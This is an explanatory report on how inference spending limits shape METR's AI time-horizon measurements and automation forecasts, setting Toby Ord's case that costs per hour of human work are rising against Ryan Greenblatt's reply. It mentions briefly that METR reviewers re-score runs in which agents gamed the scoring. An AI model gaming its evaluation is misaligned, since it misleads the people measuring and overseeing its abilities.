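# How inference budgets affect AI time-horizon trends and automation forecasts

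## What a time horizon measures, and where the spending limit enters

A time horizon measures an AI system's ability by how long skilled people need for the tasks it can complete. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself takes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in 2025, and forecasters now use its chart of time horizons against release dates to estimate when AI will take over software work and AI research.

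The time-horizon chart doesn't show how much each agent spent. An agent with a larger budget usually scores higher because it can try more approaches and check more of its work. And if an agent costs more than a person's daily wage to do a day's work, its success shows that a machine can do the work but doesn't give anyone a reason to automate it. How much either point matters for the trend depends on how time horizons are measured.

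Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments that are on average a little shorter than an English word, and the companies that sell access to models charge by the token. A model alone only produces text. To do a task it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools such as a command line, carries out the commands it writes, feeds back the results and repeats the cycle. Model and scaffold together make an agent. Every turn of the cycle uses up tokens, so whoever runs the agent has to decide when it must stop. The inference budget is the most an agent may spend on one task while running, whether in tokens, dollars or attempts. ("Inference" is the running of a finished model, as opposed to its training.)

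### How METR arrives at the number

The procedure starts with tasks of very different lengths. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 of them in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest take a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a financial backtesting tool with custom GPU code takes eight hours. METR expanded the collection to 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) breaks these down into 157 software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, five day-long research-engineering problems and 66 actions that take under a minute.

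METR then times people doing the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the 2025 paper, they made over 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if two people finish in one hour and four hours, the length is two hours. Completion times are heavily skewed, and the geometric mean keeps one slow worker from dominating the result. METR relies on estimates when it has no usable timings, as it did for 21 tasks in the 2025 paper.

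These task lengths could be too short or too long. Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, and Kwa and colleagues think the effect is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the people succeeded. But the people METR times are new to each task, which makes tasks look longer than they would be for someone who knows the work. When the team gave outside contractors a few real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour horizon therefore seems closer to two hours of a new hire's time than to two hours of an experienced colleague's.

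METR next tests the agents. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try a new model on a small development set, choose a suitable scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then do six independent runs of each task in a separate test set (the 2025 paper used eight). Each run counts as a success or a failure, and for tasks with graded scores METR sets the pass mark at roughly human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring instead of doing the task, and re-score them.

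The last step fits a curve to these successes and failures, separately for each agent:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve gives h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the probability is 0.8, which is h divided by 4^(1/β) when the formula uses natural logarithms. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 20 to 30 minutes.

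An agent may always solve some tasks near its time horizon and always fail others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for budgets because paying for more attempts can help only on tasks that the agent sometimes solves.

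The formula also assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a flexible curve. They found that difficulty for the AIs was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to the assumed straight line elsewhere. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The significance of a tenfold gain from a bigger budget should likewise depend on the starting horizon.

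The trend is a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the best models' horizons, plotted against release date. METR (2026) puts the doubling time for the whole series since 2019 at 196 days, or about seven months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for recent models, based on The Information's account of METR's update of 20 November 2026.

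That update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The models had become too capable for the earlier tasks, which METR had warned since May could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new collection adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now completes tasks that take a person about a working week. Paying a person to do one task of that length costs thousands of dollars, and running the agent may too, so the spending limit is harder to ignore than it was in 2025.

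### Where the spending limit sits

The spending limit is part of the scaffold. In the basic scaffold that Kwa and colleagues used for most models, the model writes a command, the software executes it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or the run reaches a preset usage threshold. If the run reaches the threshold first, only what the agent has produced by then counts, so a task the agent might have solved with more tokens can count as a failure in the fit.

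The number of steps an agent can take with a given number of tokens also depends on the scaffold. For OpenAI's o1, the same team used a more elaborate scaffold. The model drafts a plan, proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and scores all six twice before the software executes the one with the best score. Each step is better considered but uses several times as much text. Two evaluators could therefore give the same model the same number of tokens and still measure different horizons, because one scaffold gets through fewer steps before the tokens run out.

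METR currently limits both tokens and time, and after the runs its staff check whether the model had enough tokens. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (September 2025), Filan asked the METR researcher David Rein whether horizons were growing at a fixed or rising cost. Rein said the token limit was about 8 million and that METR tells the models what it is. He estimated that using a model on the longer tasks was still at least ten times cheaper than paying a qualified person. He expected that to change for very long tasks, and thought it would then become important to measure cost and success together.

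A limit of that size is meant not to constrain the models. Kwa and colleagues plotted success rates against token costs and wrote that they had set the limits high enough for success to level off. All the models they plotted did better with larger budgets, and most had clearly levelled off far below their maximum budget. This is decent evidence that the limits did not hold back the models of 2024 and early 2025, but it has gaps. Some models showed no clear plateau, and the plot omits o3 and o4-mini, the newest models in the study, because the team had no cost data for them. Both were trained to reason at length before answering, so they were the models most likely to benefit from a larger budget.

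Kwa and colleagues also compared the cost of running the agents with the cost of human labor. They assumed a human expert would earn $143.61 an hour, the average annual pay of a mid-level Google engineer divided by 2,000 working hours. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what the expert would have cost. They took this as a sign that agents could spend much more on inference and stay competitive. But the comparison leaves out the cost of failed runs. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, each success takes two attempts on average. Doubling the cost still leaves most of a tenfold advantage, so for that generation of models, limiting agents to a competitive price would hardly have changed what they could do.

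### Why tokens are not dollars

METR sets its limit in tokens, while employers pay wages in dollars, and the price of a token varies. Providers usually charge several times more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. An agent reads far more than it writes, because the scaffold resends the record of earlier steps each time the agent takes a new one.

Caching also affects the cost. A provider that has just processed a long text can keep the intermediate results and charge much less for that text when the next request begins with it. When Rein gave Filan the 8 million figure, he said that cached tokens ought to count differently.

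This example uses invented but plausible prices of $3 per million input tokens, $0.30 per million cached input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. An agent takes 50 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, half written by the model and half returned by its tools. By the end, the model has read about 2.45 million tokens and written 50,000. The run costs $8.10 without caching, or about $1.75 if the provider caches everything except the newest 2,000 tokens at each step. At these prices, a limit of 8 million tokens could in principle allow spending of anywhere from $2.40, if all the tokens were cached input, to $120, if all were output.

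The dollar cost of a token limit also depends on model size, because a larger model performs more computation per token and providers generally charge more for it. The cost can change over time too, since 8 million tokens from next year's model may cost a different amount than 8 million from this year's. A token limit is convenient for whoever runs the evaluation, but it has to be converted to dollars for comparison with a human.

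Even then, the cost of running the model is only part of the total. METR's July 2026 note *Metrics of Agent Ability* recommends that the spending figure ideally include everything the work consumes, such as the computing time for experiments an agent runs while optimising a program. Checking the result also costs money. In the experiment with METR's own repository, maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to grade one agent attempt, and some of the issues had taken a maintainer only five minutes to fix.

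### One curve, three horizons

The note treats capability as a function of spending. An agent that spends x reaches a score of s_A(x), and a human reaches s_H(x) at the same cost. For time horizons, the function is a performance curve H(x), the 50% time horizon of an agent that may spend up to x dollars on each task. Each point on METR's chart is then one point on such a curve. Three ways of choosing that point matter for what follows.

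The fixed-budget horizon, H(b), is measured by giving an agent the same budget of b dollars for every task, whether the task is one minute or eight hours long. In its note, METR calls scoring at a fixed expenditure the typical way to report evaluations. It considers this sufficient for most purposes if the curve reliably flattens at a fairly low level of spending, since the exact choice of b then hardly matters. A fixed budget is less useful when scores keep rising at high expenditure. But a low limit can keep a test from becoming too easy. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has measured models under a range of budgets, kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens on one set of tasks because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon.

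The plateau horizon is the level at which H(x) stops rising as x increases. It comes closest to measuring what a model can do regardless of cost, and is informative when the concern is whether a model has a capability at all, as with dangerous capabilities. METR intends its published horizons to be plateau horizons, but they are technically fixed-budget horizons with a generous token limit.

If the curve never flattens, there is no plateau horizon to report. Suppose H(x) grows in proportion to x^0.6 without end. Doubling the budget then lengthens the horizon by 52%, whether the budget goes from $10 to $20 or from $1 million to $2 million. A higher limit always gives a longer horizon, so the published number depends on where the evaluator stopped. METR's note mentions the usual practical remedy, which is to stop where the curve's slope falls below a chosen value. This gives a number for curves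 whose slope declines, but the number depends on the value chosen. Curves that keep rising do occur. The note quotes figures for AlphaCode, an AI system for programming problems, whose accuracy rose from near zero on a single try to over 15% with a thousand tries and over 30% with a million.

The choice of test tasks can also cause a plateau. If the agent has solved nearly all of them, or if the unsolved ones are all far too hard for it, success stops rising with budget, even if more spending would help on tasks of intermediate difficulty that the test lacks. A plateau on a test with few long tasks is weak evidence that more spending has stopped helping.

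For the cost-parity horizon, the budget varies by task. If a human earns w dollars an hour, the limit for a task of t hours is the human's pay for it, w·t dollars. The cost-parity horizon is the longest t for which H(w·t) is at least t, meaning the longest task that the agent completes half the time without costing more than the human. METR's note does not use this name, but it explains that when a human's performance sets the pass mark, the agent's spending need not equal the human's, though equal spending is a natural choice because the result is easy to interpret. This horizon is the informative one for automation because an employer compares the agent's cost with a wage. METR's expenditure horizon makes a similar comparison for work with graded results by finding the budget at which agent and human achieve the same improvement.

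All three readings require a measured curve, and METR's note lists several difficulties with measuring it. An evaluator can run an agent once with a large budget and record how far it has got at each level of spending, or run it afresh under each limit. The two methods agree only if the agent works the same way regardless of how much it expects to be able to spend. An agent that knows its limit may work differently under a tighter one, as a person does with a day instead of a week. According to the note, nobody knows how large this effect is in practice. An evaluator can also set one total budget for the whole set of tasks, with more of it going to the hard ones, which produces a different curve from setting the same limit on every task.

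### Two models with the same plateau

An invented example shows how far the readings can diverge. Models A and B both have a plateau horizon of 8 hours, and a human costs $100 an hour. Below the plateau the two models follow

A: H = 2 · (x/$20)^0.6 hours

B: H = 2 · (x/$400)^0.6 hours

The curves have the same shape, but reaching any given horizon costs twenty times as much with B as with A. For either model, doubling the horizon takes about 3.2 times the budget.

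| Reading | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-budget horizon at $20 | 2 hours | 20 minutes |
| Fixed-budget horizon at $400 | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Plateau horizon | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Budget needed to reach the plateau | about $200 | about $4,000 |
| Human's pay for an 8-hour task | $800 | $800 |
| Cost-parity horizon | 8 hours | about 0.7 hours |

A reaches its plateau for a quarter of the human's pay, so the wage never constrains it and its cost-parity horizon is the full 8 hours. B would cost five times as much as the human at that length. Its cost-parity horizon is the solution to t = 2 · (100t/400)^0.6, which is 0.71 hours, or about 42 minutes. The spending limit on a task of that length is $71, just enough for B to succeed half the time. On a two-hour task the limit rises to $200, but $200 buys B a horizon of only 1.3 hours. The limit grows in proportion to the task's length,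 but B's horizon grows more slowly than its budget, so beyond 42 minutes the gap between the task's length and B's horizon keeps widening.

Suppose A's successor plateaus at 16 hours but follows B's expensive curve on the way there. A chart of plateau horizons would show a doubling. A chart of cost-parity horizons would show a fall from 8 hours to 42 minutes, and a chart of horizons at a fixed $20 would show a fall from 2 hours to 20 minutes. Toby Ord's analysis of what agents cost per hour of human work raises the worry that actual AI progress has partly been of this kind. This example can't settle whether it has, and an employer would still use A for whatever A does more cheaply.

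The cost-parity horizon is also the most sensitive of the three to prices. With these curves, and below the plateau, it scales with the ratio of the wage to the price of inference, raised to the power of 1.5. Halving B's prices would raise it from 42 minutes to 2 hours, and cutting them to a fifth would raise it to the full 8 hours, without any change in what the model can do. Comparing the agent with a faster human lowers the horizon just as strongly. If the agent would replace a maintainer who works five times as fast as METR's timed contractors for the same $100 an hour, each hour of measured task length is worth only $20 in wages. A's cost-parity horizon then drops to 5.7 hours, and B's to about 4 minutes.

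## The case that measured horizons run ahead of affordable ones

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, suspects that AI agents have reached longer time horizons partly by spending more on each hour's worth of human work they do. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), he warns that METR's chart could come to show performance that is possible but not practical.

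He compares how fast horizons grow with how fast the cost of a task at the horizon grows. If both triple each year, agents keep costing the same fraction of a human wage. If the cost grows more slowly than the horizon, agents become cheaper relative to people. If it grows faster, each new horizon is less affordable when first reached than the one before. In that case, extending METR's line to month-long tasks gives the date when an agent can first do them at any price, but employers would have no reason to use it until later.

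As a hypothetical example, suppose horizons double every seven months and the cost of a task at the horizon doubles every five. After 35 months, horizons are 32 times as long and tasks at the horizon cost 128 times as much, so an agent costs four times as much per hour of human work it replaces. If agents started at a tenth of the human wage, they would pass it in just under five years. After that, tasks at the horizon would become cheaper to automate only once prices had fallen. If the price of a given capability falls by three quarters each year, every further 35 months of progress adds a year to the delay. Affordable horizons still grow exponentially, but they double every 9.4 months instead of every seven.

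Ord doesn't expect any particular capability to stay expensive. In a May 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that AI doing human-level work for 10 cents an hour would have massive implications, while the same AI at $10,000 an hour might not change much at first. How quickly its price fell would then determine when it spread.

A rough calculation gives some reason to suspect that costs have been rising. Ord estimates that over the seven years of METR's trend, models have grown about 4,000 times larger and the number of tokens they generate per task has grown about 100,000-fold. If computation grows with both, it has increased 400-million-fold. Horizons grew by a factor of several thousand, from a few seconds to a few hours. To keep the cost per hour of human work level, cheaper hardware and better software would have had to cut costs by a factor of around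 100,000. Efficiency gains have also been very large, so we can't tell from this calculation whether the cost per hour rose or fell.

### Why METR's spending totals could not answer the question

Ord wanted to know each model's hourly cost at its 50% horizon, which is the cost of running the model on a task of that length, divided by the length in hours. If a model has a two-hour horizon and running it on a two-hour task costs $30, its hourly cost is $15.

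He asked METR what it had spent on testing each model, expecting to plot the totals against release dates, but METR explained that this wouldn't work. METR wants to measure the time horizon at which each model's performance plateaus, so it keeps running the agents until performance has levelled off, and sometimes well beyond. If two models both levelled off at $10 per task, but METR stopped one at $12 and the other at $200, the second would look about 17 times as expensive only because METR had been more cautious with it.

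### Reading hourly costs from the GPT-5 chart

METR's page on GPT-5 had a chart that avoids this problem by showing whole performance curves. It plots the 50% horizon against the cost per task, both on logarithmic scales. The human curve is close to a straight line, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. The models' curves climb steeply and then flatten.

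Ord drew lines of constant hourly cost across the chart. An agent that costs c dollars per hour of human work reaches a horizon of h = x/c when it spends x dollars, so log h = log x − log c. On logarithmic axes, each hourly cost is therefore a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper rates lie further left. For each model, Ord found the cheapest line that touches the model's curve, and he calls the point of contact the sweet spot. Doubling the budget more than doubles the horizon before this point and less than doubles it afterwards.

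The sweet spot is where the average return, in hours of horizon per dollar, peaks. Ord equates it with the point where marginal returns begin to diminish, but on a curve of this shape that point comes somewhat earlier. This does not affect the dollar figures he reads off the chart.

METR's published horizons lie further along the curves, near the plateau. Ord marks the start of the plateau at what he calls the saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so that spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He concedes that the choice of one tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

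The choice of saturation rule affects the hourly cost more than the horizon. An invented curve, H(x) = 4x²/(x² + 400), with x in dollars and H in hours, levels off at four hours. Its sweet spot is at $20, which buys a two-hour horizon at $10 an hour. A one-fifth rule puts saturation at 3.6 hours and about $17 an hour. The one-tenth rule puts it at 3.8 hours and about $23 an hour, for a total of $87, and a one-twentieth rule puts it at 3.9 hours and $32 an hour. Moving from the one-fifth rule to the one-twentieth rule lengthens the horizon by 8% but nearly doubles the hourly cost.

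The readings below are Ord's and cover only models released by 2025. The last column shows how the figures for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 would change if METR's chart overstated their costs fivefold.

| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per hour of human work | With OpenAI costs cut to a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | Cheapest point | $120 | $120 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 | $0.40 |
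| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of final plateau | $13 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | $2.60 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | $24 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | $8 |
| o3 | Full 1.5-hour horizon | $350 | $70 |

For GPT-5, the cost of an attempt rises much faster than the time horizon. At $13 an hour, its 50% horizon is 45 minutes, and one attempt at a task of that length costs about $10. Raising the rate to $120 an hour extends the horizon to two hours, where one attempt costs $240. The horizon grows by a factor of 2.7 while the cost grows by a factor of about 25, and half the attempts at either length fail.

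The earlier estimates from Kwa and colleagues and from David Rein, mostly a tenth of human cost or less, seem much more favourable to the agents. Part of the difference is that Ord's cost is a cap on spending per task, and many runs finish well below it. The cap has to be high enough for the most expensive successes that contribute to the horizon, so dividing it by the horizon can give a much higher rate than the agent costs on a typical successful run.

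### From a few curves to a trend

Ord then plotted all the models' sweet spots together, and their saturation points in a second plot. In both, models with longer horizons tended to cost more in total and per hour. Only the rise in hourly cost supports his conclusion, since total cost could rise just because longer tasks take more work. If the cost of a task grows in proportion to h^a, the hourly cost grows in proportion to h^(a−1), so it rises only if a is greater than 1. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, builds his reply to Ord around this distinction between total and hourly cost in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026).

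The original essay calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. Six weeks later, in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord called it "weak evidence of a noisy trend". The second description seems to fit the chart better, because the chart covers only a handful of models and Ord did not fit trend lines or calculate correlation coefficients.

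He also never plotted hourly cost against release date, although his claim is about change over time. The figures he quotes don't rise steadily with release date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024 and Grok 4 in July 2025, and both have a best rate of $0.40 an hour, even though Grok 4 can handle much longer tasks. The expensive o3 came out between them. The comparison is also imperfect because different companies made these models, but it shows that the frontier could advance for a year without a higher best rate.

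Even a clear rise in hourly costs at the frontier wouldn't mean that existing work was getting more expensive. If an old model can do one-hour tasks at $5 an hour, and a new one can do them at $3 an hour and four-hour tasks at $20 an hour, the hourly cost at the frontier has quadrupled. But employers now pay less for one-hour tasks and have the option of automating four-hour ones. In his exchange with Greenblatt, Ord noted that sweet spots and saturation points can become more expensive even when the newer model's curve is better everywhere, and said he wasn't sure what to make of it. The example suggests that rising frontier costs delay the use of agents on the longest tasks they have become able to do, while shorter tasks may be getting cheaper.

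The evidence from 2026 is less direct. In its July 2026 note, METR draws agents' curves as flattening sooner than humans' and considers this accurate for most tasks today, so the general shape Ord relied on appears to have lasted. The note gives no new hourly costs for particular models, but it quotes the conclusion of *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2026) that reaching the frontier keeps getting more expensive while any fixed level of capability gets dramatically cheaper. That fits Ord's picture, although the finding concerns total spending, not spending per hour of human work.

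Corporate AI bills are weaker evidence, since they can grow simply because employees use AI more. In Semafor's *AI tokens may be starting to rival labor costs* (2026), executives described spending on tokens that competed with spending on staff. But one of them, Charles Phillips of the private equity firm Recognize, said that unit costs were falling while total costs rose.

### What survives if the OpenAI prices are wrong

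The dollar figures for OpenAI's models are the weakest part of the analysis. METR estimated them from the costs of o1, an earlier model, and Ord was puzzled by how far they exceeded the figures for Anthropic's and xAI's models. He wouldn't be surprised if the true costs were several times lower, and he advised against relying heavily on the comparison with human pay.

An error of that size would remove his most striking result. If his cost estimates are only three times too high, o3 at its full horizon drops from $350 an hour to about $117, just under the human rate, and GPT-5 on two-hour tasks drops to $40. None of the quoted agent costs would then exceed the cost of a person, at least before counting failed attempts and the time people spend checking the work.

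A wrong price per token multiplies every cost on a model's curve by the same factor, which shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape. So GPT-5 would still cost about nine times as much per hour on two-hour tasks as on 45-minute ones. Grok 4's climb from $0.40 to $13 doesn't depend on OpenAI's prices. Whatever the correct prices are, an agent can be very cheap on most of its work and far more expensive per hour near its limit.

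The increase from model to model is less certain. If OpenAI's costs are cut to a fifth, the best rates range over a factor of 20 instead of 100, and GPT-5's $24 on two-hour tasks is not far from Grok 4's $13 at the start of its plateau. There may still be an upward trend, but its size depends heavily on prices that METR had to guess.

A second METR chart, published with GPT-5.1-Codex, avoids the price problem by counting tokens. It includes more models, and Ord reads it as showing that longer horizons still go with more tokens. The gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others is smaller on this chart, which supports his suspicion that the dollar estimates were too high. But longer tasks would need more tokens even if efficiency stayed the same, so this correlation doesn't show that hourly costs have risen. At small token budgets, o1 does better than the newer o3 and GPT-5.

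Two features of the curves also make agents look more expensive than they need to be. First, some models gave no answer until their budget had nearly run out, so their curves stay flat and then jump, even though the models had probably made earlier progress that the scoring couldn't capture. Second, METR drew the curves by working out what agents would have achieved if it had cut them off early. Greenblatt pointed out that agents set up for a small budget might do considerably better, and Ord agreed that the curves don't show the best performance available at each cost. If these problems affect the newer reasoning models most, as they seem to with GPT-5, the curves exaggerate the trend in cost as well as its level.

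### Why longer outputs may keep raising the bill

Ord has a separate reason to expect rising costs, based on how companies train models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning, giving it problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct ones. This makes the model's answers somewhat better at a given length, and it also lets the model make good use of a much longer chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer.

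In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argues that longer outputs account for most of the improvement. In the example he examined, the first reasoning models used chains of thought about 30 times as long as their predecessors'. He estimates that the extra reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the total cost of training, but the longer outputs multiplied the cost of every use by 30. Unlike the cost of training, that cost can't be spread over more customers. The time humans need for a fixed set of questions stays the same, so at unchanged token prices, using 30 times as many tokens multiplies the cost per hour of human work by 30.

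Ord used charts that OpenAI published with o1 to compare the gains from computation while answering with the gains from reinforcement learning. On AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, 100 times as much computation while answering raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because that gain is about half as large, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. As a rule of thumb, multiplying the training by r gives the same benefit as multiplying the tokens by √r, so ten times the training is worth about three times the tokens. Later charts roughly agree. Ord estimates that o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match it.

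By the same rule, reinforcement learning can lower costs. If o3 matches o1 with a third of the tokens, the same performance costs less at a given token price. Ord worries that this way of lowering costs is becoming less available. Companies could afford to increase reinforcement learning enormously while it was a tiny share of training. Once it is as large as the initial text-prediction stage, as an xAI chart suggested it was for Grok 4, another tenfold increase makes training as a whole 5.5 times as expensive. In the preprint version, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, he concludes that most further gains from this kind of training will require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens, which will raise deployment costs correspondingly.

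This explains why hourly costs might rise, but it doesn't measure them. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's charts, some of which have no numbers on the computation axis, and the scores are percentages on exams and benchmarks. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, the research organisation Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning works largely through longer outputs, but finds the scaling data thin and expects falling prices to ease the burden. Longer outputs are a problem for time horizons only if they lengthen faster than the tasks do.

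Very long tasks could be more expensive for another reason. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, about a million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and beyond that it must rely on compressed summaries of its earlier work. In a later forum comment, Ord guessed that extra tokens help somewhat less past that limit. He had no measurements, since the usual curves stop before it.

### Value, reliability and the missing slowdown

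In Tremlett and Ord's thread, Ben West, a co-author of METR's 2025 paper, questioned whether wages are the right measure of a task's value. A constant hourly wage implies that a task that is twice as long is exactly twice as valuable, which he found implausible. He pointed to OpenAI's claim that its computing power and revenue had both been tripling each year. Ord doubted that the growth in computing power had caused the growth in revenue, and thought it more likely that revenue determined how much computing power OpenAI could afford.

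West's objection is strongest where no suitable person is available, or where an agent's speed is worth paying for. If an employer can hire someone to do the job equally well for $120 an hour, the job's high value is no reason to pay an agent $350.

Many employers also need a success rate well above 50%. The economist Basil Halperin asked in the thread what Ord's costs would imply at 99%. Under a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail during each minute of a task's human length, its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon. An agent with a 70-minute horizon then succeeds 99% of the time only on one-minute tasks. If the 70-minute task costs $100, Ord estimates that the one-minute task costs $1.43, which leaves the hourly cost unchanged at about $86. Ord warned that the 99% figure is very uncertain, because an analysis by Gus Hamilton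 suggests that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on, and Hamilton's 99% horizons differ from METR's by a factor of 20.

METR's trend can't easily prove Ord wrong. He wrote in February 2026 that horizons might keep rising partly because of increased spending on inference, and that a benchmark that doesn't account for cost might barely show the problem. He expected perhaps a little slowing in 2026 and an appreciable slowdown in 2027 or later. The rapid growth of horizons in 2026 is therefore equally compatible with his view and with the view that agents are becoming more efficient. A plot of hourly cost against release date, which Ord hoped METR would produce, could distinguish between the two views before any slowdown appears.

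## The case that spending has only kept pace with longer tasks

Longer tasks cost more whether a person or an AI agent does them. A person paid by the hour earns eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task, but that doesn't mean they work less efficiently on the longer one. Similarly, Greenblatt thinks agents' costs have risen mostly because they now complete larger tasks, and that kind of increase doesn't bring them any closer to costing more than people.

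Inference scaling usually means growth in the computation that models use while working. Greenblatt reserves the term for gains that come with a higher cost ratio, which is the cost of the agent's work on a task divided by what a human would be paid to do it. This ratio can't rise forever, because at some point employers would rather hire a person. But total cost can keep rising as tasks get larger, because larger tasks are also worth more.

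An invented example shows the difference. A human earns $100 an hour, and a first model does one-hour tasks for $10 each. The cost per task then rises eightfold twice, in two different ways.

| Model | Horizon | Human's pay | Agent's cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 hour | $100 | $10 | 10% |
| Larger tasks, next model | 8 hours | $800 | $80 | 10% |
| Larger tasks, model after that | 64 hours | $6,400 | $640 | 10% |
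| Inference scaling, next model | 2 hours | $200 | $80 | 40% |
| Inference scaling, model after that | 4 hours | $400 | $640 | 160% |

A chart of total costs would look the same in both cases. If costs grow only because tasks get longer, the agent still costs a tenth of what the human is paid, and the same step could be repeated. In the other case, each doubling of the horizon takes eight times the spending, a rate Greenblatt gives as a possible example for tasks with easily checked results. After two doublings, the agent costs more than the person.

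### Gains at the same share of human pay

Greenblatt imagines a graph like METR's that plots time horizon against budget on logarithmic axes, but shows the best available agent at each budget. He expects agents to follow a line roughly parallel to the human line on shorter tasks, at a fraction of the human cost, and then to level off. In this picture, a more capable model costs slightly less and follows the line up to longer tasks before leveling off.

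Plotting horizons against the cost ratio instead of the budget separates the two sources of progress. If a new model has a longer horizon at the same low ratio, the gain doesn't come from extra spending. Suppose the old model manages one hour at a ratio of 10% and two hours at 40%, while the new one manages three hours at 10% and six at 40%. An evaluator who tests the old model at 10% and the new one at 40% will report a sixfold gain. Spending accounts for a factor of two, and the new model would still show a threefold gain if both were tested at 10%.

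METR (2026) lists a similar measure, "human-relative cost", in its note on agent metrics, but it inverts the ratio, so a cost ratio of 10% becomes a human-relative cost of 10. This number is the same at every level of performance only if the agent's costs are a constant multiple of the human's. That is true on the straight part of Greenblatt's graph but not where the agent's curve levels off.

Better training is one way models can do more at the same ratio. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that models trained with more computation score higher at any inference budget. To get the same score, a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs roughly 25 times as much inference. Performance at a given budget has also risen over time, as Greenblatt would expect. The largest useful token budget has grown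 too, but that fits either view, because longer tasks need more tokens.

Comparisons between model generations suggest the same thing. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI with the same scaffold and budgets. They attribute the gains mainly to newer models solving harder tasks and being more reliable, and less to their using fewer tokens. This resembles an agent line that extends upward without moving far to the left. But the gains usually appeared at large budgets, and the study measured budgets in tokens, so it can't show whether the cost ratio stayed flat.

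Greenblatt's graphs use made-up data, and he presents his view of 2025 as a suspicion. He allows exceptions, such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where he thinks some of the key advances were in making good use of far more inference relative to human cost. Ord objected that METR's actual curves start much steeper than the human line, not parallel to it, so there is no long stretch where the cost ratio stays constant. In some cases, the horizon grows as about the fifth power of spending. Some of that steepness may come from the early cut-offs METR used to draw the curves.

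A reader of the post suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than horizons do. Ord uses the same test, so he and Greenblatt disagree mainly about what the result would be. The hourly costs Ord read from METR's chart are mixed evidence. GPT-5 exceeded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's longest horizon at a fraction of a human wage, but it became far more expensive per hour near its own limit.

### What wages and token limits show

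Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would be paid for the same work. This is the most direct evidence of a low cost ratio, but it is old. The best model in their study, o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes, and frontier models now complete tasks that take a person about a week.

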